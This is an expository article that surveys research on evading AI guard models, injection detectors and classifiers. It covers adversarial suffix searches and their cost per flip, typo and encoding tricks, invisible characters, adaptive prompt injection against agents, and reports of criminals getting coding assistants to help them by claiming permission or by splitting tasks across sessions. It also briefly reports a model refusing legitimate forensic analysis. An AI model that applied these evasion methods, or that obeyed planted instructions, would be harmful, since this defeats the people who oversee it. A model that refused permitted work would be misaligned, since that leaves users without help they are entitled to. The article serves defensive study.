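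Defenders could eventually gain the advantage as models get larger. In tests by Howe and colleagues, attacks on larger models took more computation for the same amount of computation used on defence. They argue that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model would take more computation than defending it. They did not observe this reversal, which depends on the trend extending beyond the models they tested and on defenders continuing to train as models grow.

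Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, examined how much computation defence needs, using the same Pythia data and an analysis plan fixed in advance. The computation for adversarial training needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as *N*<sup>0.60</sup>, where *N* is model size, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Defence therefore needed less computation relative to pretraining as models grew. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much computation for adversarial training and ten times as much for pretraining.

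That is encouraging, but whether attackers or defenders gain also depends on how quickly the computation needed for an attack grows with model size, which the exponent does not measure. The number of training rounds also varied, from about 60 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest, and this could have affected the trend. GCG is a slow way to produce training examples, as Howe and colleagues note, and a more efficient method might help the defender.

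### Fixed tests and adaptive search

Computation is a less useful measure when the attacker rents access to a model, because the price may have little to do with the number of operations. Liu and colleagues measured how many queries, minutes and dollars it took to attack Jev, the commercial typed decision model. They first tried texts they had written in advance, then a search that adapted to Jev's answers.

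The fixed texts were common prompt injections. Some told Jev which answer to give, some claimed the email had already been checked, and others imitated the end of the email followed by a finished verdict. Jev had to decide whether each email mentioned a machine-learning course. None of the injections changed a correct answer in 10,240 tests. Many tests reused the same emails with different questions or injections, so the tests are not all independent. Five common injections also failed on all 264 documents from nine other datasets, so the result is probably not specific to the email task.

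The search began with a short suffix at the end of the document and made 64 variations at a time by adding, deleting, replacing or moving words. After each batch it kept the 16 best, judged mainly by how far they raised the probability of the wrong answer, with a small penalty for length. A suffix could have at most 32 tokens and no words related to the subject of the question, so it could not add a mention of the subject or take one away. For example, when the question was whether a news item was about sport, the suffix could not include "team" or "league".

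Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the program checked each apparent flip three more times and accepted it only if at least two checks confirmed it. It then removed any words unnecessary for the flip. Liu and colleagues avoided using another language model to write the suffixes because it would have been slower than Jev and limited the number of queries.

The nine datasets included news, patents, court decisions and scientific papers. From each dataset, the team chose 20 documents that Jev classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8. The search flipped 58 of the 180 answers, or 32%, within 2,000 queries per document, using suffixes of 5 to 29 tokens. In a separate set of 28 searches on emails, 11 succeeded with 7 to 31 tokens. A search of 2,000 queries took about two minutes.

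The success rate ranged from 5% for encyclopedia entries and full scientific papers to 65% for a set of short questions. Across the nine datasets, the median successful search needed 1,380 queries. The success rate was still rising at 2,000 queries, so the measured rate depends on when the attacker stops, as it does with GCG.

This search relied on the probabilities that Jev returns. In a small comparison on three emails, with 1,500 queries each, a program that ignored them never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 0.07. The full search flipped Jev's answer on one email and reached 0.48 on the other two. But three emails are too few to show how much hiding the probabilities would hinder an attack, and LBA got results from labels alone.

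Hu and colleagues also tested adaptive search on Jev. Their twelve methods, which edited either the content or the answer options, together flipped 46.3% of its correct decisions after a review removed edits that changed the right answer. Lan and colleagues compared 30 model configurations on text tasks and found that those that resisted edited text did not necessarily resist prompt injection. A classifier that passes thousands of fixed injection tests can still be easy to fool by searching for edits that work.

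The suffixes that Liu and colleagues found do not seem to work as instructions. None of them told Jev to give a particular answer, and reordering their words removed the effect on every document. Warning Jev in the trusted question not to follow instructions in the content did not help overall. In a repeat test of suffixes designed to work on many documents, Jev gave the wrong answer on 155 of 264 documents with the warning and 122 without it. The warning reduced flips on four datasets but increased them on the other five.

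Changing the form of the question gave narrower protection. On five datasets, suffixes found for a yes/no question never flipped Jev's answer when it had to choose between named options. But when the team searched against the named options on two of these datasets, the new suffixes flipped the answer for 22 of 60 documents. The team did not test whether a single search could find suffixes that flip the answer in both forms.

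### The price of one flip

Sending a 500-token text 2,000 times uses one million tokens, which costs about four cents at Jev's price. In the email searches, 2,000 queries cost about ten cents, even though the emails had fewer than 350 tokens, because each request also contained four versions of the question with instructions, which count as input.

The 180 searches on the nine datasets cost about $25, and 58 of them succeeded, so each flip cost about 43 cents, including the failed searches. That is probably too much for a spammer who wants to send millions of different messages and earns a tiny amount from each, but it is very little for someone who needs one fraudulent invoice to pass a check.

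Rate limits would slow the search, but not necessarily by much. Zhu and colleagues cite a free service that allowed about 200 calls a minute, enough to make 2,000 queries in ten minutes. A stricter limit, or a system that detects many similar texts from one account, would be a greater obstacle. Guo and colleagues mention the risk of detection as one reason attackers want to use fewer queries.

### Reusing one suffix

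An attacker can also reuse the result of one search by finding a universal suffix, a short added text that flips many different inputs. Liu and colleagues used the same search but scored each candidate by its average effect on ten training documents. Testing up to 5,000 candidates this way takes up to 50,000 queries, or around 46 minutes at the speed they recorded on emails, about 65,000 queries an hour.

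The search produced one suffix for each of the nine datasets. These suffixes flipped 43% of the documents not used in the search (114 of 264). A neutral note in the same place flipped none. The rates ranged from 10% for news items and scientific abstracts to 67% for patents. On emails, a universal suffix flipped 14 of 30.

| | Searches | Total search cost | Flips | Cost per flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
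| A separate search for each document | 180 | about $25 | 58 of 180 | 43 cents |
| One search for each dataset | 9 | about $27 | 114 of 264 | 24 cents |

Reusing one suffix was cheaper than searching separately for each document, even with about 30 new documents per dataset. A universal search cost about $3, so at a 43% success rate it becomes cheaper per flip after about 17 documents. After 10,000 documents, it would cost less than a tenth of a cent per flip, because the attacker needs no further search queries. This assumes that the suffix keeps working. A defender who noticed the same phrase in thousands of messages could block it, although the attacker could then pay for another search.

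The separate searches missed some flips. On encyclopedia entries, they found a flip for only 5% of documents, while the universal suffix worked on 63% of new documents. The universal search had up to 25 times as many queries, and averaging over ten documents may have helped it avoid changes that worked on one of them by chance. The separate searches' 32% success rate therefore understates how many documents have a short suffix that would flip them.

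Some suffixes also worked on other tasks for the same model. Liu and colleagues added each of the nine suffixes to 20 documents from every other dataset, without further search. One suffix was found using full scientific papers and a question about whether they concerned computer science. It flipped the model's answers for 90–100% of documents in five other datasets, whose questions covered sport, companies, chemistry, astronomy and computer science.

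That suffix was the best of the nine. Across all 72 pairings of a suffix with another dataset, the success rate averaged 18%, and only 11 pairings reached 50%. But an attacker needs only one suffix that transfers well, and can compare several before using any on the real target.

This weakens the protection that query limits give. An attacker can open an account with the same model provider, write a harmless question about scientific papers, and use it to search for edits that flip the model's answer. The target mail filter or other application receives only a finished message and none of the failed attempts.

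## How guard models fare when their input is edited

An attacker could search for edits that fool a guard model, as Liu and colleagues did with Jev, but much cruder edits are often enough. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Bassani and Sanchez tested 15 open models on 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Thirteen were purpose-built guard models. The other two were Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, given two different prompts to do the same job.

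### Typos, disguised words and added tokens

Bassani and Sanchez made eleven edited versions of every request. The five mildest had a single random typo in each keyword, with a different kind of typo in each version. The other six disguised the keywords more heavily, for example by spacing out their letters. They also used GCG, the white-box search from the previous section, to find one, two or four tokens to add to the end of a request.

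The table gives miss rates for five of the models. A miss rate is the share of the 100 harmful requests that a model labelled safe, including those it missed without any edit, which an attack success rate leaves out. For typos and disguises, a request counts as missed if the model labelled any version of it safe. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model flagged, for whichever kind of typo caused the most false alarms.

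| Model | No edit | Typos | Disguised keywords | One added token | Four added tokens | Harmless, with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (IBM) | 1% | 5% | 4% | 13% | 98% | 27% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 1% | 20% | 32% | 54% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama Guard Defensive (Nvidia) | 0% | 24% | 30% | 15% | 81% | 3% |
| MD-Judge (academic) | 3% | 47% | 64% | 78% | 100% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 28% | 48% | 64% | 61% | 97% | 0% |
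| Average of all 15 | 7% | 31% | 42% | 45% | 96% | 10% |

Llama Guard 3 8B probably matters most in practice, because it accounted for 56% of guard-model downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2025. Each kind of typo alone got 6% to 13% of harmful requests past it, and choosing the best of five raised that to 20%. Five attempts is far fewer than the searches in the previous section used, and none of these typos was designed to fool a particular model.

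The added tokens were designed to defeat guard models, and four of them did so against every model at least 81% of the time. Finding these tokens requires a model's weights, which anyone can download for these models.

Putting the whole request into a simple code caused even more misses. When the attacker could choose among three codes, all 100 requests got past 12 of the 15 models. This is a large edit that changes almost every character, and most of the models apparently could not read the codes at all. Euphemisms, which Bassani and Sanchez wrote by hand, led to an average miss rate of 30%, about the same as typos.

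IBM's four Granite Guardian models seem to be the exception. They missed at most 5% of harmful requests containing typos and 7% of those with disguised keywords. But they also flagged between 7% and 62% of harmless requests containing typos, depending on the model and the kind of typo. When Bassani and Sanchez replaced letters in harmless requests with similar-looking symbols, the Granite models flagged 92–99% of those requests. The models seem to have learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of danger. This stops some attacks, but a service using these models would also reject many harmless requests from people who make typos.

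Some of the apparent robustness may also come from the attack having appeared in the training data. One published jailbreak wraps a request in layers of fiction, and the Granite models missed at most 2% of requests that used its original wording. Rewording the template while keeping its logic raised the miss rate to between 29% and 98%.

These rates concern the guard model alone. A request that gets past the guard model still has to work on the AI system behind it, which may refuse the request or fail to interpret the edited text. The 100 harmful requests were unusually explicit, so the guard models might do worse on subtler ones.

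### New prompts are a different test

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

Testing on the new prompts measures generalisation, which is how well a model handles texts unlike those it learned from. Most of these prompts present a harmful aim as ordinary business or research. They are not edited versions of the public prompts, so there is no correctly classified original to compare them with and no edit to measure. A model could do badly on them and still give the same answers when someone adds a typo.

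The two sets also contain different proportions of harmless prompts. The public set has about 500 and the new one only 10, so a model that rarely flags anything will score higher on the public set for that reason alone. Young's totals allow a comparison on harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so its drop is real. Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8% overall, but it caught 21–22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones, so almost all of its overall drop comes from the different proportion of harmless prompts.

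Llama Guard's low scores are hard to reconcile with Bassani and Sanchez's results, in which the same model missed 1% of plain requests and an average of 10% of those inside jailbreak templates. The prompts were different, and the studies may also have presented them to the model differently. Either way, a guard model's miss rate on one collection does not reliably predict its miss rate on another.

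Young suspects that some models saw the public prompts during training but could not confirm it. Some of the new prompts may also have debatable labels. One is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information), which a guard model would arguably be right to allow.

Young also found that two of the guard models sometimes carried out the harmful request instead of classifying it, which a classifier with a trained output layer cannot do. This happened in 13.6% of one model's responses and 11.1% of the other's.

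### How confident the misses are

If a detector were unsure about the attacks it missed, it could send them to a person for review. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested whether this would work for ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, which are small classifiers that detect prompt injections. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a standard collection, then kept that threshold for other kinds of text.

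The detectors did well on jailbreak prompts, missing between 1% and 14%. They did much worse on emails and tables containing instructions for an AI system to do something harmless but unwanted, such as translating its answer into another language, missing 69%, 69% and 97%. For every kind of attack Biswas tried, the detectors classified the attacks they missed as harmless with an average confidence of at least 99%.

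Biswas points out that this figure is partly a result of the low thresholds. The larger Prompt-Guard detector has a threshold of 0.004, so it misses an attack only when it assigns an attack probability below 0.4%, which means it is at least 99.6% confident that the text is not an attack.

Averaging over all the attacks, caught or missed, avoids this problem. For the unwanted instructions in documents, the average attack probability was 0.15 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.003 for the larger Prompt-Guard and 0.005 for the smaller one. Suppose a system let through any text scoring below 0.2 and sent text scoring between 0.2 and 0.8 to a person. With averages this low, at most 3% of these attacks could have scored 0.2 or more on either Prompt-Guard detector, so human review would catch almost none of them.

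A standard calibration test would not reveal the problem, because attacks are rare. One of Biswas's test sets has 60 documents with scams or misinformation planted in them and 778 harmless documents. A detector that gave every document an attack probability of zero would have a calibration error of only 60 / 838, or 0.07, on a scale where 0 is perfect. The larger Prompt-Guard's error was 0.06 on the whole set but 0.91 on the 60 attacks.

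These attacks were also new texts, but Biswas tested rewritten ones as well. A language model wrote four paraphrases of each of 91 injections, and the program kept the one that the detector scored lowest. The miss rate rose from 59% to 99% for the larger Prompt-Guard and from 65% to 87% for ProtectAI-v2. The rewriting also weakened the attacks, which worked on a small chat model 38% of the time before rewriting and 15–20% afterward. About one injection in six both got past the detector and worked. This weakening gives a detector some protection that a spam filter lacks, because an edited spam message only has to persuade a person, who can understand it despite the changes.

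### The judges that score attacks

Researchers often use another model to decide whether an attack on a chat system worked, because the system's replies have no labels in advance and reading thousands of them takes a lot of human work. Bassani and Sanchez knew which of their requests were harmful before editing them, so they did not need another model to decide.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that automated judges were only slightly better than chance at identifying harmful replies, and it shows how their mistakes can distort a comparison between attacks. The researchers used one automated judge to select replies that looked harmful, then asked people to check them, and people considered only 22% harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

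The result does not mean that judges perform near chance on all replies, because the sample left out ordinary refusals, which are easy to recognise, and every harmless reply in it had already fooled one judge. But replies like those in the sample are the ones that matter when counting successful attacks, since a reply that no judge flags is never counted.

A judge's false alarms add up when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and the errors are independent, an attack that collects 1,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, makes random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 times. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it ranked last after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

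Using several judges did not solve the problem. Sometimes almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict, and when all the others misjudged a reply, the remaining one usually did too.

### Harmless input flagged as harmful

Detectors also mistakenly flag harmless prompts. Biswas tested the three injection detectors on 339 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of them, and the two Prompt-Guard detectors flagged 19% and 13%.

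An attacker can cause such errors deliberately. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on guard models that screen an image and a text request together. The attack changes only the image. A program adjusts the pixels of a harmless photograph by at most 16 steps on a 255-step scale, so that the guard model's internal vector for it moves closer to its vectors for a varied set of harmful pictures. The attacker then posts the photograph online. When someone downloads it and asks an AI service for a harmless edit, the service refuses.

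The four guard models flagged almost none of the original images but between 76% and 86% of the altered ones. The attacker did not need to know what the user would write. By choosing which harmful pictures to imitate, the attacker could also make the guard model assign a particular offence, such as violent crime, almost 80% of the time. The main limitation is that the attack requires the guard model's weights, and images made for one model worked on the others less than 4% of the time.

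The experiment concerns images as well as text, so its rates are weak evidence about edits to text alone. But wording can raise a text detector's score too. Biswas took about 210 malicious texts and added to each a sentence telling the detector that the text was safe. The miss rate fell from 68% to 19% for ProtectAI-v2 and from 56% to 4% for the larger Prompt-Guard, apparently because the sentence resembled an injection. The extra alarms were correct, since the texts were attacks, but the same sentence in a harmless web page might cause a false alarm, which Biswas did not test. The added sentence had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model used as a detector, whose miss rate rose from 71% to 81%.

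False alarms can do harm even when no attacker triggers them. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, describes a "safety penalty" in which the protections built into AI models block legitimate security work. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a breach of its systems when its main cloud-based language model refused to analyse the forensic data.

### What attackers have used

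Spammers edit text to get past filters, often by adding a lot more. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes emails that offer reward points or gift cards and also contain stories or project notes that the filter reads but the recipient cannot see. The harmless words are meant to outweigh the suspicious ones, much as in Graham-Cumming's 2004 experiment with random words. According to Barracuda, which sells email security, attackers now also use the method against filters based on language models.

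One of Biswas's experiments suggests why surrounding an attack with ordinary text might help it evade a detector. ProtectAI-v2 gave an injected instruction an attack probability of 0.60 when 600 characters of meaningless padding surrounded it, but only 0.007 when the same amount of ordinary text did. Harmless context, rather than length, lowered the score. Prompt-Guard gave the instruction a score near zero in both cases, so the effect depends on the detector.

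Barracuda detected the million emails between April and July 2026. It does not report how many got past its own or other filters, so the count is better evidence of what attackers try than of how often they succeed. Hidden text can also reveal an attack. In an earlier analysis of more than a year of email, Cisco Talos found hidden text far more often in spam and other malicious messages than in legitimate ones. A filter can look for it by comparing the text it receives with what the recipient would see.

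Attackers have also used very small edits on a large scale. Microsoft (2026) observed a phishing campaign that put invisible characters inside words such as "funding". Inserting one character is an edit distance of 1, and the recipient sees no change. According to The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word*, the campaign reached 2.37 million messages each weekday but failed.

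Criminals who misuse AI coding assistants seem to need less effort. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of their chat logs and found no sophisticated encoding or other extensive evasion. According to a passage quoted in IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, users usually claimed to have permission and the model complied. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that others split a malicious project into pieces that each looked harmless.

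These logs are not a representative sample. They come from hackers who accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). More careful attackers may work differently. The logs also concern the assistants' own refusals, not separate guard models. These attackers had little reason to search for an edit when a plain lie was enough, so the lack of elaborate edits is weak evidence that guard models can resist them.

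## Whether a detector can escape the weakness it is meant to catch

The flips in the previous sections suggest a general argument that an attacker can defeat a model-based detector through the text it inspects. The argument has four premises:

1. The detector is a learned function, and it makes errors on texts very close to ones it labels correctly.
2. The attacker writes the text that the detector reads.
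3. The attacker can find one of these errors within an affordable budget.
4. The edited text still does its work on the person or system behind the detector.

If all four hold for a message, the attacker can get that message past the detector. Meeting all four at once is harder than meeting any one of them. If 80% of messages have an error nearby, a search finds it for half of those, and half of the edited messages still work, the attacker succeeds with only 20% of messages. That would be a poor result for a spammer with one message to send, but a serious failure for a detector that guards a bank.

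### Rejecting a text instead of labelling it

The Charmer attack flipped BERT's label on 64% of correctly labelled film reviews with a single-character edit, so at least some classifiers make many errors on texts very close to ones they label correctly. A robustness certificate would rule out such errors for a particular text, but only within the edit distance it covers.

A classifier can also avoid errors by refusing to answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that noticing something is wrong with a text is not much easier than working out its correct label. In the proof, a detector is a classifier with one extra answer, "reject". It is robust at distance *e* on a text if it labels the original correctly and, for every version within *e* edits, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Rejecting the original counts as an error,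 so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

From any such detector, Tramèr builds an ordinary classifier that never rejects and is robust at half the distance. Take *e* = 4, and suppose an attacker has made at most two edits to a message. The new classifier receives only the edited message and works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the edited message. If the detector accepts the message, the classifier uses the detector's label.
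2. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches the texts within two edits of it until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that text.

The search always finds a text that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original message, which is within two edits of the attacked one. If the search finds a different text first, that text's label must also be correct. The text is within two edits of the attacked message, which is within two edits of the original, so it is within four edits of the original. The detector is robust at four edits, so any text it accepts in that range has the correct label. The same reasoning covers the first step.

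For example, a spammer changes "Claim your free cruise today." to "Claim your fr3e cru1se today.", and the detector rejects it. The search might then drop the "r" of "your" and the full stop to get "Claim you fr3e cru1se today", which the detector accepts. That text is four edits from the original, so the detector must have labelled it spam. The classifier doesn't need the original text.

The proof uses only two properties of distance: it is the same in both directions, and going through a third text is never shorter than going directly. Edit distance has both properties, so the result applies to text, although Tramèr's examples are images. If the detector is robust on 90% of texts, the new classifier is robust on at least 90%.

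Tramèr also proved the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at two edits, a detector can reject any text that is within two edits of a text the classifier labels differently. Suppose an attacker changes a message by four edits and the detector accepts it. Some text lies halfway, two edits from both the original and the changed message. The classifier labels this halfway text correctly because it is close to the original, and it must give the changed message the same label, or the detector would have rejected it. Being able to reject texts therefore roughly doubles the number of edits a system can withstand. However, this detector also rejects unedited texts on which the classifier was not robust.

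### A check on implausible claims

Tramèr's classifier is far too slow to use. A 100-character message has up to 388 million versions within two edits, so searching them all at 1,000 texts a second would take about four and a half days. With a detector robust at ten edits, the classifier would have to search every text within five edits, up to 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> in all.

The construction helps check researchers' claims about their detectors. Anyone who claims to have a robust detector also implicitly claims to have a robust, though slow, classifier trained on the same data. Tramèr argues that such a classifier would be surprising even with unlimited computing time, because the obstacle seems to be a lack of data. Adversarial training can already make a network classify all its training images correctly under attack, but the same network does much worse on new images.

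He applied the check to 14 published detectors of altered images. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One detector's reported accuracy of 75% implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at half the distance, where the best known classifier reached 30%. None of the papers claimed such an advance. More likely, most of the teams had tested a few fixed attacks and assumed the results held for all attacks. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

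The accuracy figures that came with a mathematical guarantee closely fitted the theory. The best certified detector was 37% accurate at one distance, and the best certified classifier was 39% accurate at half that distance.

The same check works for text. BERT's robust accuracy against one-character edits to short film reviews was at most about 33%, or about 70% after training on such edits. A detector reported to have 90% robust accuracy at two edits would imply a classifier with 90% at one edit, so its tests would need close scrutiny. The reduction shows that robust detection needs nearly the same advance as robust classification, but it does not prove that robust detection is impossible.

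### Detectors of edited text

Several teams have nevertheless built programs that look for signs of editing. Tuck and Verma (2026) presented one, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, at AAAI, a large AI conference. GPS uses the classifier's gradient to rank the words by their influence on its answer. It then hides each of the top 20 words in turn and measures how far the model's vector for the whole text moves. A small neural network uses the pattern of these movements to classify the text as edited or unedited.

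Hiding an influential word moved the vector about 1.9 times as far in edited texts as in unedited ones. This fits the idea that attack programs stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text in an unstable position. Hiding random words gave almost the same ratio, so the instability seems to affect the whole text, not just the edited words.

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers. Its accuracy averaged about 88%, but ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%. The paper's summary reports accuracy of over 85%, but five of the 18 results were lower, all of them on BERT-ATTACK's word swaps. GPS did worst when it was trained on DeepWordBug's typos and tested on those word swaps. Its F1 score, which combines the share of edited texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.943 to 0.649. A program that flags every text would score 0.667 if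 half the texts were edited.

GPS was not tested against an adaptive attacker. Each attack program searched for an edit that flipped the classifier's label, and the researchers then checked whether GPS detected it. An attacker who knew about GPS would look for an edit that flips the label and also keeps the vector steady when words are hidden. The extended version, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), adds results on speed and word ranking but no test of this kind. The experiments are therefore good evidence that existing attack programs leave detectable traces, but only weak evidence that an attacker couldn't avoid leaving them.

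*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer detector that was also tested only against attackers who did not try to fool it, though they could query the classifier. The detector uses a language model trained to spot words that another model had replaced. It hides the five most suspicious words and checks whether the classifier's confidence shifts. At a threshold that flagged 10% of unedited texts, it caught between 96.3% and 100% of the texts edited by four word-swapping attacks. The tests also left out character edits, partly because spell-checkers often catch them, although a spelling corrector did not stop Charmer.

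A 10% false-alarm rate is also high for a mail filter. If 100 of 10,000 messages are edited, RTD-Guard might catch 98 of them and wrongly flag 990 of the others, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct.

*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) shows directly that a search can change the outputs of such detectors. It added words to news items and film reviews so that a detector of edited text would raise an alarm while the classifier kept giving the right label. The aim was to make moderators stop trusting the detector. The accuracy of three detectors, averaged over the classifiers for each set of texts, fell by 20 to 71 percentage points. A simple check on the classifier's confidence brought detection accuracy back to as much as 80%.

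Rusert counts these alarms as mistakes because the classifier was right. That is debatable, since someone had altered the texts. The attack also pushes the detector towards an alarm, whereas a spammer needs to avoid one. It shows that an attacker can control the detector's output by changing its input, but it doesn't measure how often one edit can both fool the classifier and escape the detector.

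Defences of chat models and AI agents do much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They deliberately set no tight limit on computation, so the result shows that the defences can fail, but not how much computation a typical attacker would need.

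### Text the attacker does not control

A developer could try to limit the attacker's control over what the detector reads. Typed decision models already keep the developer's question separate from the content they judge. That may help against planted commands, but the suffixes that flipped Jev's answers were not commands. A detector's score has to depend on the content for it to tell spam from a booking confirmation, and these edits work by changing that score.

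Judging a text partly by things the attacker did not write may help more. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes CAD, a filter for AI agents that read web pages and emails while carrying out a user's request. Those pages and emails may contain planted instructions. For each sentence, CAD computes a single vector for the user's request and the whole page together, computes it again without the sentence, and takes the difference. A small classifier uses this difference and the sentence's own vector to decide whether to delete the sentence.

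The attacker writes the planted sentence but not the user's request or the rest of the page. If the user had asked for a cheap room, an instruction to send money would probably stand out on a page of hotel prices. A spam filter has less of this context because the sender writes the whole message, but it can still use the sender's address and past behaviour.

### Hidden scores and query limits

Whether an attacker can afford a search depends on what they can see and how often they can try. Jev's probabilities helped lower the cost of flipping an answer to about 43 cents. Hiding them would make small edits harder to find, but LBA, which saw only BERT's labels, still flipped most of its answers by making larger edits.

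*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) extends the idea of hiding information to a classifier that runs on a server and returns only a label or "abstain". An attacker wins by altering a correctly labelled input so that the server returns a wrong label, and an abstention counts as a win for the defender. The paper uses proof techniques from cryptography to give a security guarantee, but only for a server that reveals nothing except its final answer, so the guarantee would not protect a guard model whose weights anyone can download.

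Secrecy is also hard to keep. Graham-Cumming beat a spam filter just by seeing which of his test messages arrived. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes in its tests that attackers know the details of the detector, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. The assumption is sensible for a test, but it overstates the danger from a sender who gets one attempt at an unfamiliar filter, since Charmer's edits usually failed on models they were not designed for.

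In theory, either side can win. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that for every classification task a model can learn efficiently enough, there is an attack that fools every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, a defence that withstands every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's resources, or both. For example, if the stronger side has a million units of computation, the result covers opponents with up to about a thousand.

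The theorem does not establish which of the two exists for spam filtering. It also allows the attacker to send any text, not just a small edit of a genuine one, and a defence can succeed by flagging attacks at a different rate from ordinary texts without identifying each one. It does show that a detector being a learned function does not by itself guarantee a feasible attack. Evidence that an attack is feasible has to come from experiments like those on Jev.

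### Fooling one model while instructing another

An edited spam message has to get past a filter and then persuade a person, who can usually read through typos, whereas a planted instruction has to get past one model and still work on another. An attack can fail because its text can't do both, as happened with most of the prompt injections that Biswas paraphrased.

The tests of CAD measure the two constraints together, because an attack succeeds only if the agent does what the attacker wanted. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and carried out simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel. The fixed attack used the same wording against every defence, while the adaptive attack changed its instruction in response to the defended agent's behaviour. The filters PIGuard and DataFilter look for malicious text, while Progent restricts what the agent is allowed to do.

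| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | User's task completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 64.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| CAD | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% |
| Progent | 7.9% | 7.8% | 62.0% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about half as often as it did with no defence. The double constraint therefore made the attack harder without preventing it. CAD did much better, and training it on altered attacks could reduce the adaptive success rate to zero with a modest loss of completed tasks. These rates are lower limits. The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one against the undefended agent, so a stronger attack must be possible.

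Progent's rate hardly changed, perhaps because rewording an instruction does not change what the agent is allowed to do. But on a second set of longer, more complex tasks, the agent completed 6.7% of users' requests with Progent, compared with 36.7% with CAD and 46.7% with no defence.

The double constraint protects least when the system behind the detector can understand things the detector cannot. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this using time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. The main model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter does not, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

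Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this proves that there are models that no prompt filter can protect if it runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the behavior of the model in their proof may be contrived, since it has to solve the puzzle and obey what it finds. Their broader conclusion that no filter outside a model can make it safe goes further than the proof, because a filter could still work well for a particular real model. But the condition that the filter does less computation than the model is realistic, since developers usually want a detector to be cheap to run. A simpler version of the problem may already occur with the codes that most of the guard models in Bassani and Sanchez's tests apparently could not read, although they did not check whether a system behind the guard models would have understood those codes.

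### Two detectors and many tries

A developer who does not trust one detector can add a second and block any message that either one flags. Suppose each detector misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Otherwise, the pair's miss rate depends on what share of the attacks missed by the first detector also get past the second. If half do, the pair misses 5%. If all do, the pair still misses 10%.

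Two language models trained on similar text are unlikely to make independent errors. The edits that Lan and colleagues found by attacking Jev also flipped about 40–50% of other models' correct decisions. If one detector missed 10% of harmful messages and a second missed 45% of those, the pair would miss 4.5%. Adding the second detector would also increase false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 10% of harmless messages would together flag 19% if their false alarms were independent.

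An attacker who can query the pair can search for a text that passes both, though this is probably harder than getting past one detector. The four premises still apply to the pair because the rule "block if either flags the text" is also a function of the text. A second layer that does not use the text, such as a fixed limit on payments, is more likely to fail independently because changing the wording cannot change the limit.

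Repeated tries help the attacker. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. An attacker needs 69 tries to have an even chance of getting past a pair of detectors that misses 1% of attempts, and seven for a single detector that misses 10%. Even if the two detectors' errors are fully independent, adding the second means the attacker needs about ten times as many tries, which is little protection against a program that can send thousands of queries.

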